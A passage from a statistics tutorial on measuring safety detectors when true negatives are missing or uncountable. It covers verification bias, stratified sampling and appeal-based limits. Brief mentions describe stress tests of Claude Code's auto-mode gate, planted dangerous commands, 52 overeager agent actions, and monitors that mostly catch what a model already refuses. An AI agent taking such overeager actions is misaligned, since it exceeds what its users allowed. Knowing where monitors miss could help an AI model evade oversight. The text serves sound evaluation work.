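Hripcsak and Rothschild (2005) point out in *Agreement, the F-Measure, and Reliability in Information Retrieval* that kappa behaves in the same way but approaches F1 instead. Evans (2025) demonstrates this in *F-measure* with 227 true positives and 81 errors. Kappa rises from 0.675 with 192 true negatives towards the F1 of 0.849 as the number of true negatives increases to nearly 40,000. In the worked example, kappa for harassment is 0.816 and F1 is 0.818.

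Researchers sometimes recommend the Matthews correlation over F1 because it uses all four counts. Crall's result weakens that argument for detectors of rare harm. If a detector correctly leaves 98,700 harmless conversations unflagged, the true negative count hardly affects the correlation, and an evaluator who can't obtain that count loses little by reporting precision, recall and the Fowlkes–Mallows index. The argument is stronger for test sets with similar numbers of harmful and harmless items, where true negatives are few enough for their count to affect the correlation.

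The limit still does not justify the faulty loop, which treats an enormous number of true negatives as zero. This puts the Matthews correlation at −0.158, at the opposite end of the range from the limit.

### Text spans, images and continuous streams

So far, the true negatives existed but the code failed to count them. For some tasks, there is no natural number to count. If a detector has to mark the passages in a chatbot's reply that reveal personal data, we can count its correct marks, its wrong marks and the passages it missed, but there is no obvious way to count the passages it correctly left unmarked.

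One way to count true negatives is to include every possible run of consecutive words. A reply of 200 words has 20,100 of them, so one wrong mark in a harmless reply gives a false positive rate of 0.005%. A reply of 400 words has 80,200, so the same mistake gives a rate of 0.001%. The detector would seem to improve just because the reply was longer. Evans adds that even in a document of fixed length, people divide the text into parts differently, so the true number of parts is unknowable.

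Object detection in images has the same problem. A program draws a box around each object it finds, but it could have drawn countless others. For this reason, *Defect Detection in Photolithographic Patterns Using Deep Learning Models* (2025), which concerns flaws in microchip patterns, advises against any metric that relies on true negatives. Many programs start from a finite list of candidate boxes, but counting those doesn't help much. *Identifying Out-of-Distribution Samples in Real-Time for Safety-Critical 2D Object Detection* (2022) notes that the list can contain tens of thousands of boxes per image and grows with the image's size. The false positive rate then stays near zero even at low thresholds, and it changes with the image size.

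Radiology has a better solution, the free-response ROC curve. In an ordinary ROC study, the radiologist gives each image one rating for how likely it is to show disease, so every healthy image is a potential true negative. In a free-response study, the radiologist marks and rates each place that seems suspicious enough to report. The textbook chapter *The FROC paradigm and visual search* traces the method to a 1961 hearing experiment. Listeners pressed a button whenever they heard a tone against background noise, without knowing how many tones there would be.

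The curve avoids true negatives by using a different denominator for each axis. The vertical axis is recall, the number of correctly located lesions divided by the number of lesions. The horizontal axis is the number of false marks divided by the number of images. This isn't a proportion and can exceed 1, because one image can have several false marks. Each threshold gives one point on the curve.

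The same approach works for text. If 500 replies contain 80 passages of personal data, and the detector marks 60 of them along with 100 passages that contain none, its recall is 75% and it makes 0.2 false marks per reply. The evaluator can count everything needed for both numbers, but still has to decide how close a mark must be to count as correct. For a round lesion 10 mm across, the chapter suggests accepting any mark within 10 mm of the centre, but it warns against a rigid rule and says the decision should depend on the clinical use. For personal data, a mark that covers half a phone number might be enough to alert a reviewer but not enough to remove the number automatically.

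#### Alarms per hour or per day

When a detector runs on a continuous stream, false alarms can be counted per unit of time instead of per image. Neurologists, for example, use software to find epileptic seizures in recordings of brain activity, which can last for days. *SzCORE* (Dan, Pale and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standard for testing this software that uses recall, precision, F1 and false alarms per day. It excludes accuracy and specificity for two reasons. If the unit is a seizure, there is no definite number of "non-seizures" to count. If the unit is one second of recording, non-seizure seconds are so numerous that every program gets an extremely high specificity, which has little clinical meaning. A later competition, described in *Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection* (2025), used the same four measures and ranked entries by F1.

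A detector can have a low false-alarm rate by raising one alarm that never ends, as *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (2025), a study of seizure detection in newborns, points out. If any overlap between alarm and seizure counts as a detection, this detector catches every seizure and may register only one false alarm in the whole recording. SzCORE limits this problem by splitting any alarm longer than five minutes. A constant alarm then becomes 288 alarms a day, and all but the few that overlap a seizure count as false. SzCORE also merges alarms less than 90 seconds apart and accepts an alarm up to 30 seconds before a seizure or 60 seconds after it. Dan and colleagues concede that these settings are somewhat arbitrary. Anyone who reports alarms per hour for a detector that monitors a software agent would need similar rules and would have to publish them, because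 the count depends on them.

Another option is to divide the stream into units, such as days, that can be counted as true negatives. To test alerts about disease outbreaks, *What's unusual in online disease outbreak news?* (2011) counted each day without an alert as a true negative if it fell outside the periods when an alert would have been correct. It counted each false alert as a false positive, so the false positive rate is a proportion of days only if each topic gets at most one alert a day.

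Network engineers can count negatives in packets or fixed time windows. *Event-Native Symbolic-Temporal Spike Encoding Framework for Heterogeneous Cyber Streams* (2026) counts an attack as detected if at least one alarm occurs during it, but measures false positives as the share of harmless packets or messages during which the alarm is on. It subtracts this false positive rate from the share of attacks detected to get a single score, with a warning that the score isn't a conventional statistic because the two rates use different units.

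Fixed time windows make every count possible, including true negatives, but the choice of window length can change the result. *Evaluation Methodology for Machine-Learning-Based Network Anomaly Detection* (Anjum, 2026), a work-in-progress draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, reports on a detector whose ROC area was 0.916 with 30-second windows. The area fell to 0.509 with 10-second windows and 0.553 with 60-second windows, little better than guessing. The draft would require evaluators to state the window length, and it recommends repeating the main comparison with a neighbouring length.

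### Should evaluators ignore true negatives?

Some evaluators leave out true negatives even when they could count them. Crall quotes a good argument for this from ecologists. To find out whether two meadow flowers tend to grow in the same places, a researcher compares the sites where each occurs. Adding sites in swamps and cities, where neither grows, shouldn't make the flowers look more closely associated. Likewise, adding harmless greetings to a test shouldn't make a harassment detector look better, and it doesn't raise precision, recall or F1.

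Search engine users, similarly, care about the relevant pages they get and the irrelevant ones they have to skip. Counting the billions of pages correctly left out of the results helps nobody. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn’t measure*, accepts that F1 is "not unreasonable" for someone interested in only one class, but denies that it is ever the best measure and objects to its spread from search to fields where both classes matter.

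Precision, recall and F1 don't measure how often a detector flags harmless conversations, which matters to the people having those conversations. The harassment detector had 900 correct flags, 300 false alarms, 100 misses and 98,700 true negatives, so it flagged 0.3% of harmless conversations. If the same flags and misses had come from a small forum with only 1,000 true negatives, it would have flagged 23% of harmless conversations, but its precision, recall and F1 would be the same.

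Powers also shows that a system can get a high F1 by guessing. In English text, "water" is a noun about 90% of the time and a verb about 10%. A program that always labels it a noun has 100% recall and 90% precision for nouns, so its F1 is 0.95, although it can't distinguish nouns from verbs. Similarly, a safety detector that flags everything gets an F1 of 2p / (1 + p), where p is the share of units that are harmful.

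Anjum describes a test where this happened. Flagging every window would have given an F1 of 0.582, and three of the eight detectors scored almost exactly that. Their ROC areas were between 0.17 and 0.22, far below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. An evaluator who saw only the F1 scores might have thought the three detectors were mediocre and needed some tuning.

In Ji and colleagues' deliberately difficult stress test of Claude Code's auto mode, auto mode had a recall of 19% and a false positive rate of 19.8%, so it was no more likely to block a dangerous action than a permitted one. Its recall and its precision of 55% don't reveal this without the number of permitted actions. F1 is misleading here, since auto mode scores 0.28 and a gate that blocked every action would score 0.72.

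Powers recommends informedness, which is recall minus the false positive rate. It is zero for any detector that ignores its input, whether it flags everything, nothing or a random half. Auto mode's informedness in this test is −0.01.

Informedness has the opposite weakness when harm is rare, because it barely changes as false alarms increase. If the harassment detector's false alarms doubled to 600, its informedness would fall only from 0.897 to 0.894, because 600 is a tiny share of 99,000 harmless conversations. Precision would drop from 75% to 60%, and moderators would notice the extra 300 cases. So an evaluator can't replace precision with informedness, and needs the true negatives mainly to show how the detector affects harmless users.

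### Recovering the count by subtraction

An evaluator who knows the total number of units, N, can usually get the missing count without another loop:

TN = N − TP − FP − FN.

For harassment, this is 100,000 − 900 − 300 − 100 = 98,700.

N has to use the same unit as the other counts. The three categories together have 982 true positives, 320 false positives and 128 misses, all counted per decision. If the evaluator subtracts these from 100,000 conversations instead of 300,000 decisions, TN comes out at 98,570 and accuracy at a plausible but wrong 99.55% instead of 99.85%. Subtraction also counts every leftover unit as a true negative, so N should exclude timeouts and other units without a verdict unless the evaluator has decided to count them as "no flag".

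Subtracting true positives, false positives and false negatives from the total gives the number of true negatives only if reviewers labeled every unit. Suppose they read only the 1,200 conversations that a detector flagged for harassment, and find 900 correct flags and 300 false alarms. If the detector also missed 100 harassing conversations, the reviewers never see them, and the subtraction counts them as true negatives.

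| Harassment | Reviewers label everything | Reviewers label only the flags |
|---|---|---|
| Misses found | 100 | 0 |
| TN by subtraction | 98,700 | 98,800 |
| False positive rate | 0.303% | 0.303% |
| Decision accuracy | 99.60% | 99.70% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.90% | 100% |
| Recall | 90% | 100% |

The error barely changes the false positive rate, because 100 conversations are a tiny share of the 99,000 in the denominator. The change would still be small if 1% of the unflagged conversations contained harassment, nearly ten times as many as in the example. The true false positive rate would then be 0.306%. Recall would be 48%, but the evaluator's table would still show 100%.

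An evaluator who has labelled only the flagged conversations can report precision. They can also divide the number of false alarms by the total number of conversations to get a rate, such as 3 false alarms per 1,000 conversations. This rate doesn't require a count of true negatives, and an operator can use it to estimate how many harmless conversations the detector will interrupt. To calculate recall, the evaluator also needs labels for conversations the detector didn't flag.

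## Estimating recall when only flagged items were reviewed

Few operators have the resources to label all 100,000 conversations, as the reviewers in the worked example did. Most review only the flagged conversations, which they have to check anyway to decide what to do about them. For harassment, this would produce the same 1,200 labels whether the 98,800 unflagged conversations contained 100 cases (90% recall) or 900 (50% recall).

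### Verification bias

Medical researchers call the resulting error verification bias. Doctors usually biopsy patients with a suspicious scan but not those with a normal one, so they learn the true condition mainly for patients who tested positive. Cronin and Vickers (2008) give a hypothetical example with 500 patients in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*.

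| Scan | Patients | Biopsied | Disease found | Disease expected among all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Doctors biopsied 75 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans but only 40 of the 400 with normal scans. They found the disease in 50 of the first group and 5 of the second, so a researcher who uses only the biopsied patients reports a recall of 50/55, or 91%. (Medical papers call recall "sensitivity".) This is too high because doctors biopsied a much smaller share of the patients with normal scans and so missed more of the disease among them. Begg and Greenes published a widely used correction in 1983, which applies the disease rate among the biopsied patients in each group to the whole group. This gives about 67 cases among the patients with abnormal scans (two thirds of 100) and 50 among those with normal scans (one eighth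 of 400), so the corrected recall is 67/117, or 57%.

The correction assumes that, within each row, the patients who got a biopsy resemble those who didn't. If doctors picked the 40 patients with normal scans because they had other symptoms, one eighth is probably too high. Under the same assumption, precision needs no correction. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot et al., 2011) points out that a test's predictive values, which include precision, stay unbiased if the decision to verify depends only on the test result. An operator therefore gets a sound estimate of precision by reviewing all flags or a random sample of them, but not by reviewing only the flags that users complained about.

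Researchers often overlook the problem. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, Reid, Lachs and Feinstein found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

### Near misses and user reports

Safety teams usually have some labels for unflagged items, but the detector often influenced which items were labeled. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes an industrial pipeline for catching attacks on language models. The pipeline prioritizes detections and samples with low or borderline confidence scores for human review, and it selects detections and near misses by risk, novelty and possible effect on customers. This is a sensible way to improve a detector, because borderline cases are where it needs correcting, but the resulting labels are poorly suited to measuring recall, because an attack that the detector confidently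 scores as harmless is less likely to reach a reviewer than one just below the threshold. In the extreme case, where the evaluator uses the detector's own decisions as the reference labels, recall is 100% by construction.

User reports depend less directly on the detector, but they are incomplete. Suppose users report 30 of the 100 harassing conversations that the detector missed. An evaluator who knows of no other misses would calculate a recall of 900/930, or 97%. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues at Pinterest note in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) that people underreport many harms and that some users don't report content they were looking for. On Pinterest, the share of views that go to violating content correlates only weakly with the number of confirmed user reports. Reports are likely to be even less complete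 for chatbots, because someone who asks for instructions to build a weapon and gets them has no reason to report the conversation.

### Labeling a random sample of what the detector passed

Catalog of Bias, in *Verification bias*, suggests giving the reference test to a random sample of participants. For a detector, that means drawing unflagged items at random and labeling them. Suppose reviewers read 2,000 of the 98,800 unflagged conversations and find two cases of harassment. The estimated number of misses is then

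98,800 × 2/2,000 = 98.8,

and the estimated recall is 900/998.8, or 90.1%. This is almost exactly right, but only because the sample happened to contain two cases. The same procedure can give quite different answers.

| Cases of harassment found in 2,000 | Chance of this result | Estimated misses | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 27% | 49 | 95% |
| 2 | 27% | 99 | 90% |
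| 3 | 18% | 148 | 86% |
| 4 | 9% | 198 | 82% |
| 5 or more | 5% | 247 or more | 78% or less |

An evaluator who finds two misses in a sample of 2,000 should therefore report an interval. The 95% confidence interval runs from 12 to about 357 misses in the whole set, which puts recall between roughly 72% and 99%.

About one sample in eight contains no harassment, so its estimated recall is 100%. Cronin and Vickers found a published example of this problem in a study of a cervical cancer test. Of the 435 participants, 122 had the definitive examination, which found no disease in anyone who had tested negative. The study reported a sensitivity of 100% after correcting for verification bias, but one missed case would have reduced it to 70%.

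If a sample of unflagged conversations contains no cases, the evaluator can still estimate an upper limit on the proportion missed. By the "rule of three", the upper 95% limit is about 3/n, where n is the sample size. For a sample of 2,000 conversations, this is 0.15%, or 148 misses among the 98,800 unflagged conversations, so recall is probably at least 86%.

*Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 real conversations with a mental health AI, uses this rule. Clinicians read a random 600 without seeing the automated systems' decisions and judged whether each contained suicidal thoughts or self-injury and whether the AI had offered crisis resources. The study gives a rule-of-three limit on misses rather than an estimate. For 600 conversations, that limit is 0.5%, or 100 of the 20,000. A limit on recall would also require the number of conversations that the system handled correctly.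 If it handled 400 correctly, 100 misses would mean a recall of 80%.

Some papers use "false negative rate" to mean the share of unflagged items that are harmful. For harassment, this share is 100/98,800, or 0.10%, while the real false negative rate (1 minus recall) is 10%. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), reviewers read 4,800 conversations that a language model had labeled non-toxic, found four toxic ones, and reported a false negative rate of 0.083%. Toxic conversations are so rare on GitHub that recall could still be low. The sample also left out the conversations that a second model had picked as likely errors, which contained most of the mistakes.

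#### How many labels a random sample needs

In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) calculate how many labels it takes to estimate the share of items that are harmful to within 20% of its value, with 95% confidence. It takes 865 labels if 10% of the items are harmful, 9,508 if 1% are, and 95,941 if 0.1% are.

Harassment makes up about 0.1% of the 98,800 unflagged conversations in the worked example. Because the pool is limited, the evaluator needs fewer labels than with an unlimited supply, but still about 48,000. When the detector catches most of the harm, recall changes much less than the number of misses. An error of 50% either way, from 50 to 150 misses, only moves recall between 95% and 86%. Estimating the misses to within that error takes about 13,000 labels. Wei and colleagues' annotator labeled about 600 short comments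 an hour, so this would take around 22 hours, and longer for long conversations.

### Stratified sampling

Most of the 13,000 conversations would be obviously harmless. An evaluator can label fewer conversations by reading a larger share of the suspicious-looking ones and then correcting for the uneven sampling. This is stratified sampling, and for harassment it works as follows.

1. **Score.** Run a classifier over all 98,800 unflagged conversations to estimate how likely each is to contain harassment. The detector's own score will do, but a different model is more likely to notice what the detector overlooked.
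2. **Bin.** Divide the conversations into groups (strata) by score.
3. **Pilot.** Label a small random sample from each bin, say 50 conversations, to get a rough idea of the share that is harmful.
4. **Allocate.** Divide the labeling budget among the bins. If bin h has N_h conversations and a share p_h of them is harmful, the standard deviation of its labels is σ_h = √[p_h(1 − p_h)]. The best allocation gives each bin a number of labels proportional to N_h × σ_h.
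5. **Label.** Draw that number of conversations at random within each bin, and have people label them.
6. **Reweight.** Calculate the harmful share in each bin's sample, p̂_h, and average these shares according to the size of the bins:

p̂ = Σ (N_h / N) × p̂_h,

where N is the total number of unflagged conversations. The estimated number of misses is N × p̂.

Suppose the 100 misses fall into three bins as shown below. The evaluator doesn't know the values in the third column. The labels still total 2,000, and their allocation is close to the best possible.

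| Score | Conversations | True misses | Labeled | Misses found | Each one represents | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2,000 | 80 | 500 | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| Medium | 16,800 | 15 | 700 | 1 | 24 | 24 |
| Low | 80,000 | 5 | 800 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Total | 98,800 | 100 | 2,000 | 21 | | 104 |

The estimated recall is 900/1,004, or 89.6%. An evaluator who forgot to reweight would apply the rate of 21 in 2,000 to all unflagged conversations, estimate 1,037 misses and report a recall of 46%.

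The standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically falls from the truth, is 33 misses with this design. It would be 70 for a simple random sample of 2,000, and getting it down to 33 that way would take about 8,400 labels. Evaluators can calculate the standard error as the square root of the estimated variance,

Var(p̂) = Σ (N_h / N)² × (1 − n_h / N_h) × p̂_h(1 − p̂_h) / n_h,

where n_h is the number of labels in bin h, and multiply it by N to get a number of misses. (Wei and colleagues print the middle factor squared, but the textbook formula has no square there.)

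This formula gives the low bin a variance of zero because the sample from it contained no harassment. But by the rule of three, zero cases in 800 is compatible with up to 300 misses among the 80,000. With 300 misses, recall would be about 69%. If the classifier has a blind spot, such as a language it handles badly, most of the harassment in that language would end up in the low bin. Stratified sampling would still be unbiased, meaning that estimates from many repeated samples would average out to the true value. But a single sample can easily contain none of these conversations, so it's risky to label too few conversations from the low bin.

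The pilot can also lead to a poor allocation of labels when harm is this rare. Fifty conversations from each bin would probably include about two cases of harassment in the high bin and none in the others. Wei and colleagues add one imaginary harmful item and one imaginary harmless item to each pilot sample so that every bin gets some labels. Here, that rule would assign about 1,600 of the 2,000 labels to the low bin and only about 70 to the high bin. The standard error would be 56, much closer to that of a simple random sample. They recommend larger pilots for rare harm, and their simulations show that adding more bins doesn't help. An evaluator who repeats the measurement every month could use the previous month's results instead of a pilot.

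### Savings in a simulation, and recall on Reddit

Wei and colleagues tested the method on CivilComments, a collection of comments on news sites that people have labeled for toxicity. They built a crude filter that removes any comment containing one of ten keywords, and ran it on 1.7 million comments, about 100,000 of them toxic. The filter removed 57,000 comments, and 58% of these were toxic. Its accuracy was nearly 95%, but it caught only a third of the toxic comments. (A filter that removed nothing would have been 94% accurate.)

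Every comment in the data set has a label, so Wei and colleagues could hide the labels, reveal one whenever a sampling method selected a comment, and count how many labels each method needed. The target was the share of comments left up by the filter that were toxic, which was 4.1%. The stratified methods in this table used eight bins.

| Sampling method | Labels needed to get within 20% | Labels needed to get within 5% |
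|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 2,247 | 35,942 |
| Stratified by a simple word-based classifier | 1,242 | 19,936 |
| Stratified by RoBERTa, a language model trained for the task | 940 | 15,025 |
| Stratified by RoBERTa with ideal bins and allocation | 353 | 5,639 |

An estimate within 20% puts the filter's recall between 28.9% and 37.9%. The last row is only a benchmark, because finding the ideal bins requires the labels the evaluator is trying to avoid collecting. Of the practical binning methods, putting equal numbers of comments in each bin worked better than using equal score ranges. The saving should be smaller for a detector whose misses the binning classifier all scores as harmless. CivilComments is a fairly easy case because a keyword filter misses a lot of blatant abuse.

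Wei and colleagues then estimated what share of personal attacks six Reddit forums had removed in December 2022. They labeled 400 visible comments per forum. On r/politics, 7% of the visible comments were personal attacks, and moderators had removed 0.77% of all comments. On r/legaladvice, 1.5% of the visible comments were personal attacks, and moderators had removed 7.65% of all comments. The text of removed comments wasn't reliably available, so they assumed that every removal was a personal attack. This gave a recall of 9.9% for r/politics and 83.6% for r/legaladvice.

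Both figures are upper limits, but only the one for r/politics is informative. Even if every comment removed there was a personal attack, moderators removed only about one personal attack in ten. On r/legaladvice, moderators also remove many off-topic comments. If only a tenth of the removals there were personal attacks, recall would be 34%. The published interval of 81% to 86% doesn't account for this possibility because it covers only the sampling error in the visible comments. Human moderators made some of the removals, so neither figure is the recall of an automated detector.

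### Giving every item its own chance of selection

Bins are a simple way to give suspicious items a higher chance of selection, but the chance can also vary from item to item. If the evaluator selects item i for labeling with probability q_i, each harmful item found counts as 1/q_i items, and

recall = (sum of 1/q_i over harmful items that the detector flagged) / (sum of 1/q_i over all harmful items found).

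*PinSieve* (2026) describes a system that passes some content automatically, sends the rest to reviewers, and uses such weights to estimate its miss rate. The system has to record each item's selection probability when it selects the item, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it later. It also caps extreme weights, which makes the estimate steadier but can bias it. In the worked example, a cap of 50 would make any miss from the low bin count for 50 conversations instead of 100, so estimated recall would tend to be too high.

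Pinterest has used weights of this kind every day for over a year. Dobi and colleagues select items with a probability that depends on how often users saw them and on a risk score from the company's safety models. At the same labeling budget, samples contain 6 to 11 times as much violating content as they would without the risk score. The score affects only which items get labeled, not the labels themselves, so a bad score makes the estimate less precise without making it wrong on average. In a simulation where the score became much less informative, the confidence interval widened by 63%, but the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true value. Relying too heavily on the score also makes the estimate less precise. When Dobi and colleagues raised the score to the fourth power, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few items with low scores then had very large weights.

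Pinterest measures how much violating content users see, not a detector's recall, but an operator could estimate misses by drawing the same kind of sample from unflagged items. A language model supplies most of Pinterest's labels, and when violations are this rare, its false alarms can greatly inflate the estimate. If it wrongly marked one in a thousand harmless conversations as harmful in the worked example, it would add about 99 false misses to the 100 real ones.

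*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines bins with individual weights to estimate how often a classifier is wrong. On a breast cancer data set, weights alone did slightly worse than a simple random sample of the same size (50 labels), because the scores were a poor guide to the errors. Adding bins made the design 1.65 times as efficient as random sampling. On a set of handwritten digits, weights alone were 3.4 times as efficient as random sampling and the combination was 2.2 times as efficient, so the combination isn't always better.

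All these methods require knowing each item's chance of selection, which is unknown for items found by searching. *RealCompanion* (2026), a data set of long-term conversations with chatbots, includes 1,227 messages drawn without regard to whether answering them requires memory of earlier conversations, and 373 that its creators found by searching for messages that do require it. It keeps the two groups separate and calculates rates only from the 1,227, because a rate from the combined set would describe neither group.

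### Planted harm, known incidents and pooled flags

Evaluators can avoid searching through harmless traffic by planting harmful items in it. Anthropic did this when it inserted dangerous commands into testers' sessions with Claude Code. The evaluator knows how many items were planted and can plant enough for a narrow confidence interval, but the measured recall applies to the planted mix. Suppose the harassment detector catches 95% of open insults and 45% of veiled threats, and nine tenths of real harassment is open insults and the rest is veiled threats. Its recall would be 90% on real traffic but 70% on a planted set with equal numbers of each. The evaluator can reweight the planted results to match real traffic, but only after estimating the real mix, which again requires a random sample.

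The choice of planted requests can also inflate a detector's measured recall. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), monitors caught a larger share of the harmful requests that the model refused than of those it answered. A test set of mostly refused requests would therefore overstate recall on the harmful requests that the model answers, where the monitor is most needed.

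Known incidents avoid the problem of an artificial mix, but they leave out whatever nobody noticed, as do the 52 overeager actions in Anthropic's test of auto mode. They help explain why a detector failed but are a poor basis for estimating how often it fails.

Recall is also hard to measure for search engines because, as Wei and colleagues point out, the relevant pages they miss could be anywhere on the web. A common solution is pooling, in which evaluators merge the top results of several search engines, have people judge everything in the pool and treat all other pages as irrelevant. A safety team can pool the flags of several detectors in the same way. Suppose a second detector flags 60 of the 100 harassing conversations that the first one missed. The first detector's measured recall is then 900/960, or 94%, which is closer to the true 90% than the 100% from reviewing its flags alone.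 The other 40 conversations are still not counted because both detectors missed them.

Pooling works better if the detectors differ, for example if one matches keywords and another is a language model. If a detector tested later catches some of the 40, those correct flags will count as false alarms under the old labels, so reviewers need to read whatever it flags outside the original pool. *Beyond Simulations*, the study of the mental health AI, also looked at conversations that a language model judge had flagged and the safety classifier had missed. The study rightly reports this figure separately from the random sample of 600, because the figure leaves out everything that the judge also missed.

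#### Capture-recapture

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same calculation seems to work for estimating how many harmful conversations there are, including those that neither the detector nor users caught. If the detector correctly flags 900 conversations, users correctly report 600, and 570 are on both lists, the estimated total is 900 × 600 / 570 = 947. The detector's recall would be 900 / 947, or 95%.

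This estimate assumes that users are equally likely to report a harassing conversation whether or not the detector flagged it. In this example, they reported 570 of the 900 flagged ones (63%) but only 30 of the 100 missed ones (30%), probably because blatant harassment is easier for both people and software to recognize. The estimated total is therefore too low and the recall too high. The error can go the other way if the software blocks flagged messages before anyone sees them. Users can't report those messages, so the overlap between the lists shrinks, which raises the estimated total and lowers the estimated recall.

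In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) reject capture-recapture for a related task, estimating how many posts a platform wrongly removed. The two lists are the errors found by an internal audit and those found through appeals. An obviously wrong removal is more likely to be on both lists, and they consider the estimate "unstable to the point of uselessness".

### Limits from appeals and confirmed reports

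Agarwal and colleagues at Meta propose using appeals and reports to set limits on the number of errors instead of estimating it. Each successful appeal reveals one wrongful removal, so the number of successful appeals is a lower limit on the number of wrongful removals. The true number may be much higher, since most people don't appeal. An estimate would require the people who appeal to resemble those who don't, but the lower limit holds even if they differ, though it becomes less informative. The paper is purely theoretical and includes no tests on real data.

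Suppose a platform declares in advance that at most 3% of its removals will be wrong, then removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal. Without any sampling, the platform can tell that at least 4.7% of its removals were wrong, so it missed its target. Some reversals may have been mistakes or gestures of goodwill, but the conclusion holds unless more than 36.2% of them were, because 30,000 genuine reversals are enough to reach 3%. If appeals arrive steadily, the breach becomes visible after about 64% of them.

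Confirmed reports limit recall in the same way. If the platform leaves up 140,000 posts and later removes them after confirming users' reports, it missed at least 140,000. It can't have made more correct removals than removals, so

recall ≤ 1,000,000 / (1,000,000 + 140,000) = 87.7%.

Recall then cannot meet a 95% target, however good the platform's own audit looks. Subtracting the 47,000 reversed removals from the million removals lowers the limit to 87.2%. For the harassment detector, with 1,200 flags and 30 confirmed reports of misses, the limit is 1,200/1,230, or 97.6%. Since reviewers have checked all the flags, the operator can use the 900 correct ones instead and get 900/930, or 96.8%. The true recall of 90% is well below both limits.

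Replacing the million removals with an audit sample's estimate of the correct ones can make the upper limit on recall too low. Agarwal and colleagues give an example with 100 removals, all correct, and five confirmed misses, where recall is at most 95.24%. If a sample happened to put precision at 95%, the calculated limit would be 95%, which the true recall could exceed. An evaluator using the audit has to take the upper end of its confidence interval for precision.

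#### What the limits assume

The calculations are simple, but they depend on how the platform keeps its records.

- Every reversal must concern one of the removals in the denominator and count only once. Reversals made in June can't simply go with removals made in June, because some concern posts removed in May. A database of restored posts may also mix successful appeals with mass restorations after a software fault.
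- The reviewer who hears the appeal must apply the same policy, with the same strictness, to the same evidence. If the user supplies new context, the original decision may have been right on what was known then. The same goes for reports of missed posts.
- The target must apply to this particular group of removals, and the platform must have fixed it beforehand without using the appeal results. Otherwise the 4.7% is still a lower limit on the error rate, but there may be no promise that it breaks.
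- For the limit on recall, the removals must include every route by which the platform takes down harmful posts of the kind in question. If another system had correctly removed a further 500,000, the limit would be 91.5% instead of 87.7%.

When the check reveals a breach, Agarwal and colleagues consider mismatched records the most likely cause and advise platforms to rule them out before blaming the moderation.

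Agarwal and colleagues first tried comparing reversals with an audit instead of a target, and found that this can't detect bad moderation. The platform would raise an alarm if there were more reversals than the largest number of wrongful removals that the audit's confidence interval allows. But if moderation gets worse and the audit measures it correctly, that maximum rises along with the reversals. As long as the assumptions hold, reversals can exceed the maximum only when the interval misses the true value, which for a one-sided 97.5% limit happens at most 2.5% of the time, however bad the moderation is. An alarm therefore indicates a problem with the audit or the records.

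#### Why a clean result proves nothing

If reversals stay below the target, the platform may have moderated well, or few users may have appealed. The platform could also have rejected appeals it should have granted, which would lower the count but leave the wrongful removals in place. If the moderation system and the appeal reviewers misread a policy in the same way, the resulting errors won't show up as reversals.

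If users can appeal only 2% of the removals, the platform can't reverse more than 2%, so the check can't find a breach of a 3% target even if every removal was wrong. Agarwal and colleagues want platforms to label such cases "uninformative" and to set the criterion for that label before looking at the data. When the check could have found a breach but didn't, they recommend the wording "no contradiction detected". To find out whether the platform met its target, somebody has to label a random sample of the removals that nobody appealed.

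## Averaging over categories: micro and macro

Most safety detectors look for several kinds of harm, so an evaluator gets a separate precision and recall for each category. Readers usually want one figure for the whole detector. For the detector in the worked example, overall recall is 88% or 63%, depending on how the evaluator averages the categories.

### Three averages

A micro average adds up the counts from all categories and calculates the ratio once:

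micro precision = Σ TP_c / Σ (TP_c + FP_c)

micro recall = Σ TP_c / Σ (TP_c + FN_c)

micro F1 = 2 Σ TP_c / (2 Σ TP_c + Σ FP_c + Σ FN_c)

The subscript c stands for a category, and each sum runs over all categories. In the worked example, the sums are 982 true positives, 320 false positives and 128 misses, so micro precision is 982/1,302 and micro recall is 982/1,110.

A macro average calculates the ratio for each category first and then takes the plain mean. With K categories,

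macro precision = (1/K) Σ P_c

macro recall = (1/K) Σ R_c

where P_c and R_c are the precision and recall for category c.

A support-weighted average also starts from the separate ratios, but it gives each category a weight equal to its support, the number of harmful units n_c = TP_c + FN_c:

support-weighted metric = Σ n_c M_c / Σ n_c

where M_c is the precision, recall or F1 for category c.

| Average | Precision | Recall | F1 |
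|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | 0.754 | 0.885 | 0.814 |
| Macro | 0.850 | 0.633 | 0.651 or 0.726 |
| Support-weighted | 0.757 | 0.885 | 0.812 |

Macro F1 has two values because evaluators use two formulas for it, which are compared below.

Support-weighted recall always equals micro recall, because multiplying a category's recall by its number of harmful units gives its true positives. Support-weighted precision differs slightly from micro precision, which weights each category's precision by its number of flags.

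Support-weighted F1 is harder to interpret. The *sklearn.metrics.f1_score* documentation page for scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, warns that the weighted score may not lie between precision and recall. Opitz proves that an additional error can raise the score, and finds no clear reason to prefer it to accuracy.

### Why the averages differ

Harassment accounts for 1,200 of the 1,302 flags and 1,000 of the 1,110 harmful labels. The micro averages are therefore close to harassment's own precision of 0.75 and recall of 0.90. The weapons category hardly affects them. If the detector had missed all ten weapons conversations instead of eight, micro recall would have dropped only from 88.5% to 88.3%.

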